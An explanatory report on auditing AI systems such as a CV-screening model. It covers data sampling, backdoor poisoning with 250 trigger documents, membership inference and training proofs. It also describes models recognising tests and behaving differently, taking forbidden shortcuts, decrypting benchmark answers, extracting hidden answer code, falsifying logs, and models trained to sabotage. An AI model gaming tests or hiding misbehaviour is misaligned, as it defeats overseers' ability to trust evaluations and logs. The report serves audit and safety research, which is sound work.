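Road tests revealed a problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, and the cause was in their software. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on the road and found nitrogen oxides far above the legal limit, although the cars had passed their laboratory tests. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million vehicles contained software that could cause this difference between laboratory and road results.

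A team from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California San Diego later examined the compiled software from the cars' engine controllers. The software compared the distance a car had travelled over time with stored profiles of the official test drives. If they matched, it kept emissions low, and otherwise it relaxed the emission controls. In their documents, the engineers described this as a function related to engine noise. The researchers then built a tool to search about 900 versions of engine software for such mechanisms, and found a possible cheating device in more than 400.

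The stored profiles were settings, not program instructions, so a reviewer who read only the instructions would have seen a comparison with some curves without knowing that the curves described official tests. This is another reason to collect the settings along with the code.

The provider of a CV-screening system could cheat an audit by making the system recognise the auditor's account and send the auditor's CVs to a fairer model. Code review has a good chance of finding such a rule. It is much less likely to help if the model has learned during training to recognise tests, because the code then contains no such rule.

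### Trade agreements and source code

The Huawei reviews were done under an agreement with the company. Many recent trade agreements restrict governments' power to compel foreign companies to reveal their code, because software companies feared they would have to hand over their code to enter a market, and that it would then be passed to local competitors.

The CPTPP, a trade pact among mainly Pacific countries that took effect in 2018, bars members from demanding access to another member's source code as a condition of sale. The ban applies only to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as it took effect in 2020, has a similar ban without these limits and also protects algorithms expressed in source code. But it lets a regulator or court obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination,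 enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

These clauses bind governments, so they do not prevent a provider from opening its code to an auditor under contract. They also allow a regulator to demand the code of a particular hiring tool that it suspects of discrimination. It is less clear that they would allow a law requiring every foreign provider to show its code to a private auditor before selling its product, because the North American exception covers regulators and courts and refers to specific cases. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as an algorithm "expressed in" source code.

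Governments have become less sure they want such restrictions. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for similar rules in World Trade Organization talks, to leave room for domestic debate on regulating technology companies.

### Code review with AI

Even without legal obstacles, auditors rarely have time to read all of a provider's code. The analysts who examined Huawei's products could not have done so effectively without scanning tools, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. Older scanners mostly look for known patterns. An auditor can now ask a language model a question in ordinary words, such as where an application might leave the system without being scored, and have it trace the answer through many files. The model can also summarise years of changes to the code and write tests.

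AI systems were already finding serious flaws in 2025. That August, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 more that nobody had planted. Models have improved considerably since then.

Those were security flaws, however, and a tool can often confirm one by making the program crash. The surname check never crashes and does exactly what its author intended. It is a fault only because of its effect on women, so a model asked to find bugs may miss it. The auditor would do better to ask the model which applicants each filter is likely to exclude.

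False alarms are another difficulty, as they were when GPT-6 Astra examined the stroke-prediction models. For code, the auditor can require a test with every reported fault and run it before accepting the report, but there is no such test for faults that the model misses.

Comments, the notes programmers leave in code to explain it, can also mislead a language model reviewing the provider's code. The model may treat a false comment as true or follow an instruction hidden in one. The auditor can remove the comments and repeat the review, though the model then loses the honest explanations too. Few providers would send their secret training code to a competitor's model, which limits the choice of reviewer. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a machine inside the provider's offices.

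## Examining the training data

The training data determine most of what a model learns. A chat model's data often come from thousands of sources, including websites, books and program code. An auditor can ask five questions about the data, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and did the provider have a right to use them? | Licences, contracts, logs of web collection, records of users' consent |
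| What do they contain? | Random samples, searches of the whole dataset |
| Whom do they represent? | Counts by group, compared with outside statistics |
| Has anyone tampered with them? | Records of changes, file fingerprints, searches for suspicious documents |
| Did the provider train the model on these data? | Training logs, saved copies of the model, repeated training steps |

An auditor who checks items one at a time can easily miss a problem with representation. Suppose every text in the screening model's data is lawful, genuine and polite, but only 8 per cent of the texts about hotel managers describe a woman. The auditor has to count to find this, preferably in the real data, since synthetic or incomplete records can hide a gap between groups. The auditor also has to choose a figure for comparison. The share of women among current hotel managers may reflect past discrimination, so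 the share among qualified applicants is better, if it is available. Human ratings need the same attention, because raters who treated career breaks as a warning sign could have taught the model to do so.

### Sources and rights

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The auditor reads the contract for a licensed collection. For web pages, the auditor checks when the provider's software copied each page and whether the site had barred such software.

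These records are often poor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that found licensing and attribution problems in widely used datasets. Whoever assembled a dataset may have released it under a permissive licence without owning its contents. The auditor should therefore trace some items back to their original publishers rather than rely on the supplier's assurance. A language model can help guess where an unlabelled text came from, but its answer may be made up.

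Two laws require providers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, using a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The provider must name the large public datasets it used, say whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data, and list the web domains that supplied the most content (the top 10 per cent, or fewer for small companies). California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. Developers must say who owns or supplied the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected the data.

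Neither law gives outsiders the data or requires an auditor to check the summary. But an auditor can test the claims in a published summary, for example by searching the training files for customer chats if the provider says it used none. The EU's list of domains is less useful for finding rare faults, since a harmful site with a few hundred pages would fall far below the list's cut-off.

### What a random sample can miss

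Nobody can read a billion documents, so auditors take samples. If a fraction *p* of the documents is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains no faulty ones is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the auditor checks a sample of 4,000 documents and finds nothing wrong. If the fault rate in the dataset were above about 0.075 per cent (3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size), this result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.075 per cent. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference to this calculation, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

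A clean sample is good evidence that a fault is not common. If the auditor wants to know whether more than one text in a thousand advises employers to avoid mothers, 3,000 clean texts are enough. But a fault found in only 0.075 per cent of a billion documents would still affect 750,000 of them, so a clean sample could come from a dataset with hundreds of thousands of faulty documents.

Suppose that a billion documents include 250 harmful ones. A sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would need to read about 12 million documents for a 95 per cent chance. At one document a minute, that would take one person about 100 working years.

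A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to damage a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise.

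The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

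The attack was crude, and a scan for random text would find most of these documents. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In a related test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Still, an attacker with a subtler aim could write fluent documents that such a scan would miss. File fingerprints would not help either if the attacker had put the documents on the web before the provider collected them. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it shows only whether the file has changed since the code was recorded.

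Auditors can improve their chances by sampling where faults are likely. Suppose a program scans all billion documents and flags a million as odd, including 200 of the 250 harmful ones. A random sample of 4,000 flagged documents has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one harmful document. This approach depends on the program detecting the kind of oddity that harmful documents have. Even data that pass every screen can produce a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

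### China's sampling standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the standard, providers are to sample each source, such as a website or a data supplier, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content includes "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not use the source.

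An appendix gives methods for assessing the training data as a whole. For each type of data (text, images, audio and video), the assessor picks at least 4,000 items at random and checks them by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. The assessor then uses software such as keyword lists and classifiers to check at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent of those items must pass.

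The hand check allows up to 160 faulty items in 4,000. With a fault rate near 4 per cent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a moderately dirty dataset from a very dirty one. But a dataset of a billion documents could include 40 million faulty ones and still pass. The software check has a higher pass mark and covers far more data. In a dataset of that size, it would almost certainly cover some of the 250 harmful documents, about 25 on average, but it would flag them only if somebody had put the right words on its list.

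The standard counts 29 types of risk as faults, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to sex discrimination and breach of copyright. Combining them in one pass rate makes the result hard to interpret. A dataset in which 1.9 per cent of the texts were sexist and the rest faultless would pass both checks. An auditor elsewhere could borrow the sample sizes but should report a separate rate for each kind of fault.

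The assessor also checks provenance, including whether at least 10 per cent of the open datasets have a valid licence or authorisation, and examines at least 10 per cent of the records of data purchases. From the data the provider collected itself, the assessor picks 1,000 items and looks for a record of when and where each came from. For 100 of these, the assessor also checks whether the owner had forbidden collection. Every item must pass, but 100 clean items show only that the rate of violations is probably below 3 per cent.

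Despite these thresholds, the catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the standard only as recommended, and the appendix on methods is for reference only. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the many organisations that drafted it, so companies again helped write the criteria for judging them. Companies still have a reason to comply, because the standard supports the official registration of AI services.

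### The search of LAION-5B

An auditor who knows what to look for can search a whole dataset instead of sampling it. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory did this with LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to online images, with captions. LAION, a German non-profit, had published the list for anyone to use, and companies had trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

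Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, looked for child sexual abuse material mainly with PhotoDNA. This tool computes a fingerprint from an image's appearance, so even a slightly altered copy can match the fingerprints of known abuse images that child-protection organisations keep in databases. Thiel also searched for images that resembled the matches. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 results. The researchers did not look at the abuse images. They reported the matches to an American child-protection centre, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

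404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outsiders validated 1,008. A random sample of 4,000 links would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of including any of the 3,226.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. It released a cleaned version the following August, after comparing the original with about 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian organisations and a further list from Thiel. LAION (2024) writes that it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008, and that many of the others were probably dead. It considers 2,236 an upper limit and says this refutes claims of many thousands. But the limit covers only material that somebody had already identified, because a fingerprint list cannot match unreported images. Thiel's wider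 search had found new images that outsiders later verified.

LAION had filtered the data before release and concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough. Its own software had given most of the abuse images a score above 0.99 for how likely they were to be unsafe, but millions of other images had similar scores. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication.

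Withdrawing the dataset did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models that companies had already trained. It also dealt with only one kind of fault. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. Many fingerprint searches for abuse images would have missed these pictures, because the lists they check against do not include ordinary family photographs.

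Thiel and Human Rights Watch could search LAION-5B because it was public. Most providers keep their training data secret, so only an auditor with access could search it in the same way.

### Tracing an output to training data

An auditor who finds a bad output can look for its cause in the training data. Training data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to an output, or how the output would have changed if the provider had left that document out. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae et al., 2024) describes three families of methods.

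The most accurate way to measure how certain documents affect a model is to retrain it without them and compare the results. One such method involves training more than 100,000 networks on different parts of a dataset, which is not feasible for a large chat model.

Auditors can use less compute by searching for training documents that the model represents internally in much the same way as the output. But a similar document did not necessarily cause the output. If the screening model gives a low score to a CV with a career break, this method might find other CVs with career breaks, even though the model learned the penalty from management handbooks that praise unbroken service.

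The third family estimates the effect of a document without retraining. Its most practical version for chat models, the influence function, calculates

*g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

*g* measures how the output would respond to small changes in the weights, and *g*ᵢ measures how training document *i* pushes the weights. *H* describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change, and its inverse converts the document's push into an estimated shift in the weights. A large result, positive or negative, suggests that the document influenced the output.

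Calculating *g*ᵢ for every document takes about as much computing as training the model. The auditor can compress the results and reuse them for later questions, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that storing them for 60 billion stretches of text would take about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). In mid-2024, nobody had established how accurate the compressed version was on the largest models, and Cheng and colleagues expected a practical tool to take another two to five years. The method is also poorly suited to models trained in several stages, as chat models are.

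Attribution is therefore best used to find leads. The auditor could take the 500 documents with the largest estimated effect on the low scores, repeat only the last stage of training without them, and see whether the gap between men and women narrows. If it doesn't, the cause may be spread over millions of documents or lie outside that stage.

### Testing whether a document was used

An auditor with the full training data can search it for a document. Without that data, or if the provider may have left something out, the auditor can try membership inference, which means looking for traces of the document in the model's behaviour. A model generally gives a higher probability to text it trained on, but it also does so for text that is easy to predict or resembles its training data, so it is hard to tell which of these explains a high probability.

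Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) ran an unusually well-controlled test by repeating a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before training, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the data. The institute's model had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the passages these documents replaced, so it was a nearly perfect comparison.

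Adding a document to the training data once made the model assign it a slightly higher probability on average. But scientific papers that the researchers never added also became more probable, because the model had trained on related papers, and this increase was larger than the effect of adding a paper. An auditor who only compared the two models' probabilities could have wrongly accused the provider of training on those papers.

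Even with the ideal comparison model, the test was poor at identifying single documents. Its standard version flagged 3.8 per cent of the added documents when the researchers set it to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others. If an auditor tested 1,000 documents and the provider had used half of them, the test would correctly flag about 19, wrongly flag 5 and miss 481. If the provider had used only 10 of the 1,000, nearly all the flags would be wrong. A refined version flagged 8.8 per cent of the added documents, and more if the auditor could set a separate threshold for each kind of document.

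Collections are much easier to test. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the provider had trained on the documents, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They needed 87 pairs when they compared the model with an earlier version, which an outsider is more likely to have. A single journalist would learn little from such a test, and a newspaper might learn a lot, but only if it also had similar articles that the provider could not have used. Repetition also makes documents easier to detect, and the test caught most scientific papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

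Fine-tuned models can reveal much more. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a test that identified 66.3 per cent of the training examples at the same 1 per cent false-positive rate. The model was GPT-2, which is old and small, so the figure may not apply to a current chat model. But if the hotel chain had fine-tuned a small model on past applications, an auditor would have good reason to check whether the model revealed whose CVs it was trained on.

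A provider can also weaken the evidence by paraphrasing documents before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own to prove a copyright claim. A negative result is even weaker evidence than a positive one, because the tests miss many documents that were used in training.

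### Proving which data produced a model

A provider could show the auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one. One simple check is to compare the dataset's token count with the count in the training logs. If the logs record 12 trillion tokens and the dataset contains only 9 trillion, the provider must explain whether it repeated some of the data or left some out of the audit.

A proof of training data is a more rigorous check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define it as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Their version works as follows:

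1. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. It gives the verifier these copies, the data and the training code.
4. The verifier tests the model on small samples of data from each interval. A model briefly remembers recent data especially well, so the copy saved just after a batch should show the strongest memory of it.
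5. The verifier repeats the training for a few suspicious intervals and checks that the weights come out nearly the same.

The first step prevents a developer from choosing convenient starting weights, such as the finished ones, and inventing a training history to fit them. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. But Choi and colleagues accept that a procedure that uses little computation is almost certain to miss a change to only a few documents. It could reveal that a provider had hidden a large collection of private CVs, but probably not that it had hidden 250 poisoned texts.

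The same sampling problem arises when an auditor repeats individual training steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a client that pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals a record of every step before the auditor chooses which ones to check, so it cannot tidy up only those. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

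1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5 per cent for one false step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten.

The auditor can save time by concentrating on steps with unusual records instead of choosing steps purely at random. This shortened the audit by 49 per cent in one test and 67 per cent in another when the company had secretly changed how strongly the model learned from some steps. But the audit took 38 per cent longer than with purely random checks when the company had skipped steps in a way that looked ordinary. The researchers decided how many checks to make using their knowledge of the planted faults, which a real auditor would not have.

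Other methods build the evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed record that lets a verifier check whether the training included or excluded a particular piece of data. On a model with about 2 billion weights, keeping the record slowed training by up to 19 per cent and used up to 11 per cent more memory. In practice, the method relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the disguised software that signs the record.

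Cryptography could also protect the provider's secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data, such as how many CVs came from women, and receive an answer and a proof of it without seeing the data. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical for training.

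Reinforcement learning also makes training data harder to examine. At this stage, a chat model learns from answers it produces during training, so nobody has the full data beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the procedure of Choi and her co-authors does not cover such cases.

None of these proofs shows that the data were good. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the company has honestly declared. Even if a provider proved that it trained the screening model on thousands of sexist hiring manuals, the auditor would still have to judge whether that was acceptable.

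### Why the same data can yield different models

Even an auditor who knows all of the training data cannot work out from it how the model behaves. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the documents in random order. Choi and colleagues note that small variations in hardware calculations also prevent any two runs from producing exactly the same weights.

Some of these differences may be minor. The Allen Institute trained the late stage of OLMo 2 1B on the same data in different orders. Banaei and colleagues tested whether the model had used a collection, and found that a differently ordered run worked almost as well for comparison as the run with the matching order. The test needed 14 pairs of documents instead of 13. But this result concerns average effects on documents, and two models that agree on average can still treat a particular CV differently.

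The provider's training choices probably matter more. The provider may repeat some sources ten times and use others once, adjust the weights more strongly at some stages, or reward different answers in later training. In the poisoning experiments, three ways of mixing the same kind of poisoned text into the data all produced working backdoors, but further clean training weakened the backdoors at different speeds.

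An auditor cannot tell whether a model is biased from the balance of its training data alone. Later training may have corrected an imbalance, for example. Cen and Alur argue that evidence from a system's outputs can be definitively tied to that system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. If only 8 per cent of the texts about hotel managers describe women, the auditor can report that imbalance in the data but cannot infer the model's scores from it.

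## Examining the model

To learn how the screening model treats women, the auditor has to run it. A criterion such as "the model must not discriminate by sex" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which applicants to try, what to count or how big a difference is acceptable. The auditor should settle these points in writing before the first run, since anyone who has already seen the results can usually find a measure that makes the model look good or bad.

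### From a criterion to a test

The auditor first chooses which property to test, such as whether the model puts forward a smaller share of women than of men, or whether it gives the same CV a lower score under a woman's name. A model that penalises career breaks could fail the first test and pass the second, because both versions of each CV contain the same breaks.

The property being audited also affects how much evidence the auditor needs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. If the question is whether an agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough to show that it does, and the auditor mainly has to avoid missing any. To support a claim about how the model treats women in general, the auditor needs a large,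 representative sample.

The auditor next chooses the population of inputs, meaning all the cases the conclusion should cover. For a conclusion about the hotel chain, the auditor could draw at random from the applications the chain received in the past year. The provider's own sample CVs would be a poor substitute.

The auditor then needs a measure and a threshold. Selection rates of 90 and 84 per cent differ by 6 percentage points, and so do rates of 10 and 4 per cent. But the ratio is 0.93 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, so a model can meet a limit on the gap and fail a limit on the ratio, or the reverse.

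Finally, the auditor decides how many trials to run. A chat model may score the same CV differently each time, and running each CV several times shows how much the scores vary. But running 100 CVs ten times each is not equivalent to testing 1,000 applicants, because the sample still contains only 100 people.

### A result on the four-fifths line

Suppose the auditor runs the applications of 1,000 men and 1,000 women through the model, and it selects 300 of the men (30 per cent) and 240 of the women (24 per cent). The gap is 6 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.80, exactly the minimum under the four-fifths rule.

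A different sample of applicants would have given slightly different figures. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. With *n* applicants in each group and selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the interval for the gap is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

This comes to 6 points plus or minus 3.9, or about 2 to 10 points. For the ratio, the auditor divides and multiplies 0.80 by

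exp(1.96 √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*np*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*np*₂)])

This factor is about 1.16, so the interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.93.

The auditor can be fairly confident that the model puts forward women less often than men, because the interval for the gap excludes 0 and the interval for the ratio excludes 1. But the auditor can't tell from the data whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80. If the model had put forward one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.797 and the model would have failed.

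More applicants would help only if the true ratio is not close to the 0.80 threshold. With 10,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the interval would still run from 0.76 to 0.84. If the observed ratio were 0.75, with 30 per cent of men selected, the auditor would need about 5,300 applicants per group for the whole interval to fall below 0.80. The criterion should therefore include a rule, set in advance, for cases where the interval includes the threshold.

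Paired CVs give a more precise result than unpaired ones from the same number of applications. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 CVs under both a man's and a woman's name, and the model puts forward 300 of the men's versions and 240 of the women's. If 80 CVs succeed only under the man's name and 20 only under the woman's, the confidence interval narrows to about 4 to 8 points for the gap and about 0.74 to 0.86 for the ratio, which still includes the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The pairs measure only the effect of the name, whereas the four-fifths rule concerns the selection rates of actual applicants.

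### Private tests and repeated tests

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked, and that they protect their criteria against gaming. A provider can tune its model to tests it knows, which is a good reason to keep some tests private.

Public tests can also be unreliable even when the provider is honest. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, but its answers have leaked into academic papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A provider that runs the model on its own servers may keep a copy of everything the auditor sends, so the auditor needs new private tests for each audit.

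The auditor should also repeat some of the provider's tests, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. A provider has usually run far more tests than an auditor has time to repeat. Suppose it reports 400 results and 40 are wrong. If the auditor repeats 40 tests chosen at random, the sample has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one wrong result. If all 40 repeated results match, the auditor has some reason to trust the rest.

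Repeating a test with the provider's grading code also repeats any mistakes in that code, so the auditor should grade some answers independently. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, that led evaluators to underestimate one Claude model by 16 per cent.

### When the test differs from real use

A large sample is misleading if its inputs differ from those the product normally receives. An auditor who writes CVs will tend to write tidy ones, while real applicants send crooked scans and half-finished forms. Answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who seemed to work for AI companies. An auditor who writes like a safety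 researcher might therefore get more cautious answers than a hotel recruiter would.

The measure can be unrealistic too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software projects' maintainers would not have accepted half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a popular programming test. Likewise, the screening model's choices might match the auditor's list of qualified applicants while its explanations mislead recruiters.

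Testing the screening model alone is also a mistake, because it leaves out the hotel chain's instructions and the surname check. For agents, the surrounding software also affects how capable a model appears. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors caused more than half of the failures in some tests, and that adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10 per cent.

### Models that recognise a test

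Many models can now recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased during the training of o3 and newer models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

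Models sometimes act differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

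A model may behave better when it is told that it is being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

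*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found the opposite pattern. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in ordinary use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. This may explain part of the effect on Fable 5.2, because the added line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour.

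An auditor should measure how a model's behaviour in real use differs from its behaviour in tests, rather than assume it is somewhat worse. One way is to run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, and another is to compare test results with records of real use. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, because auditors need records of real use to study common behaviour and artificial tests to find rare or future dangers.

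Making tests more realistic can reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes to an automated auditing tool: a filter that rejects implausible messages before the tested model sees them, and more detailed scenarios. Together they cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47 per cent. But the more realistic scenarios also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models apparently missed them. In those cases, a clean result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an opportunity it noticed.

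Evaluation awareness should be a smaller problem for the hiring test than for tests of dramatic misconduct, where the situation can look contrived. If the auditor sends each CV separately, in the hotel chain's usual format, hardly anything distinguishes it from a genuine application.

### Records that do not match events

Auditors depend on logs to learn how an agent reached a result, and logs can be wrong even when everyone is honest. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked the records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a respected public ranking of agents. In an airline customer-service test, one type of agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program. The program graded only 51 per cent of the agent's runs, and the system stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs, the agent's 13-point deficit against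 a more specialised rival disappeared.

The archive also mixed up the agent's actions with its grader's. The grading program checked answers by carrying out the correct actions itself, and in 68 per cent of 2,334 records the system saved these in the agent's list of actions. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. None of the errors produced a warning or an implausible score. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks of Liu's report.

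Agents can also falsify records, as some of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack did. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the logging system as critical security infrastructure.

A cryptographic seal on a log can reveal changes made after sealing, but not entries that were already missing or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A sealed log kept by the software running the agent revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's log with records from the services the agent used, such as the database or the email server.

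Accurate logs may still lack the necessary detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows an agent queried a database but doesn't include the query or the result. A record of the screening model's score is of little use if the provider didn't keep the text that reached the model after filtering.

The auditor also needs a rule for scoring runs in which the model may have cheated. In its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. For instance, the model had extracted hidden source code containing an expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates what the model can do without cheating, while counting it as a failure may understate it. If the choice makes a large difference, the auditor should report both results.

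### Automated auditing agents

Nobody can conduct and read thousands of conversations with every new model, so auditors increasingly use AI agents for part of the work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that the company tested on models with planted faults.

| Agent | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a model's hidden goal | 13% of attempts |
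| Many investigators with pooled findings | Find the same goal | 42% of attempts |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test that distinguishes models with a given behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Find planted behaviours without knowing what they are | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its activations to find the hidden objective that human teams had looked for in the 2025 auditing game. A single investigator often fixed on an early theory, so pooling the findings of many helped. But Anthropic had used the same model while developing the investigator, so the investigator's success rates may be too high. The red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, but people still had to decide which of its many suspicious transcripts mattered.

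Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, works in a similar way. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the resulting conversation for traits such as deception. For version 2.0, Anthropic ran each tested model through 181 scenarios with each of two auditor models, and three judge models scored every transcript. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how provocative the scenarios are.

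A blind test at Anthropic shows why people still need to read transcripts. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones for comparison. A human researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts that Petri produced for the audit.

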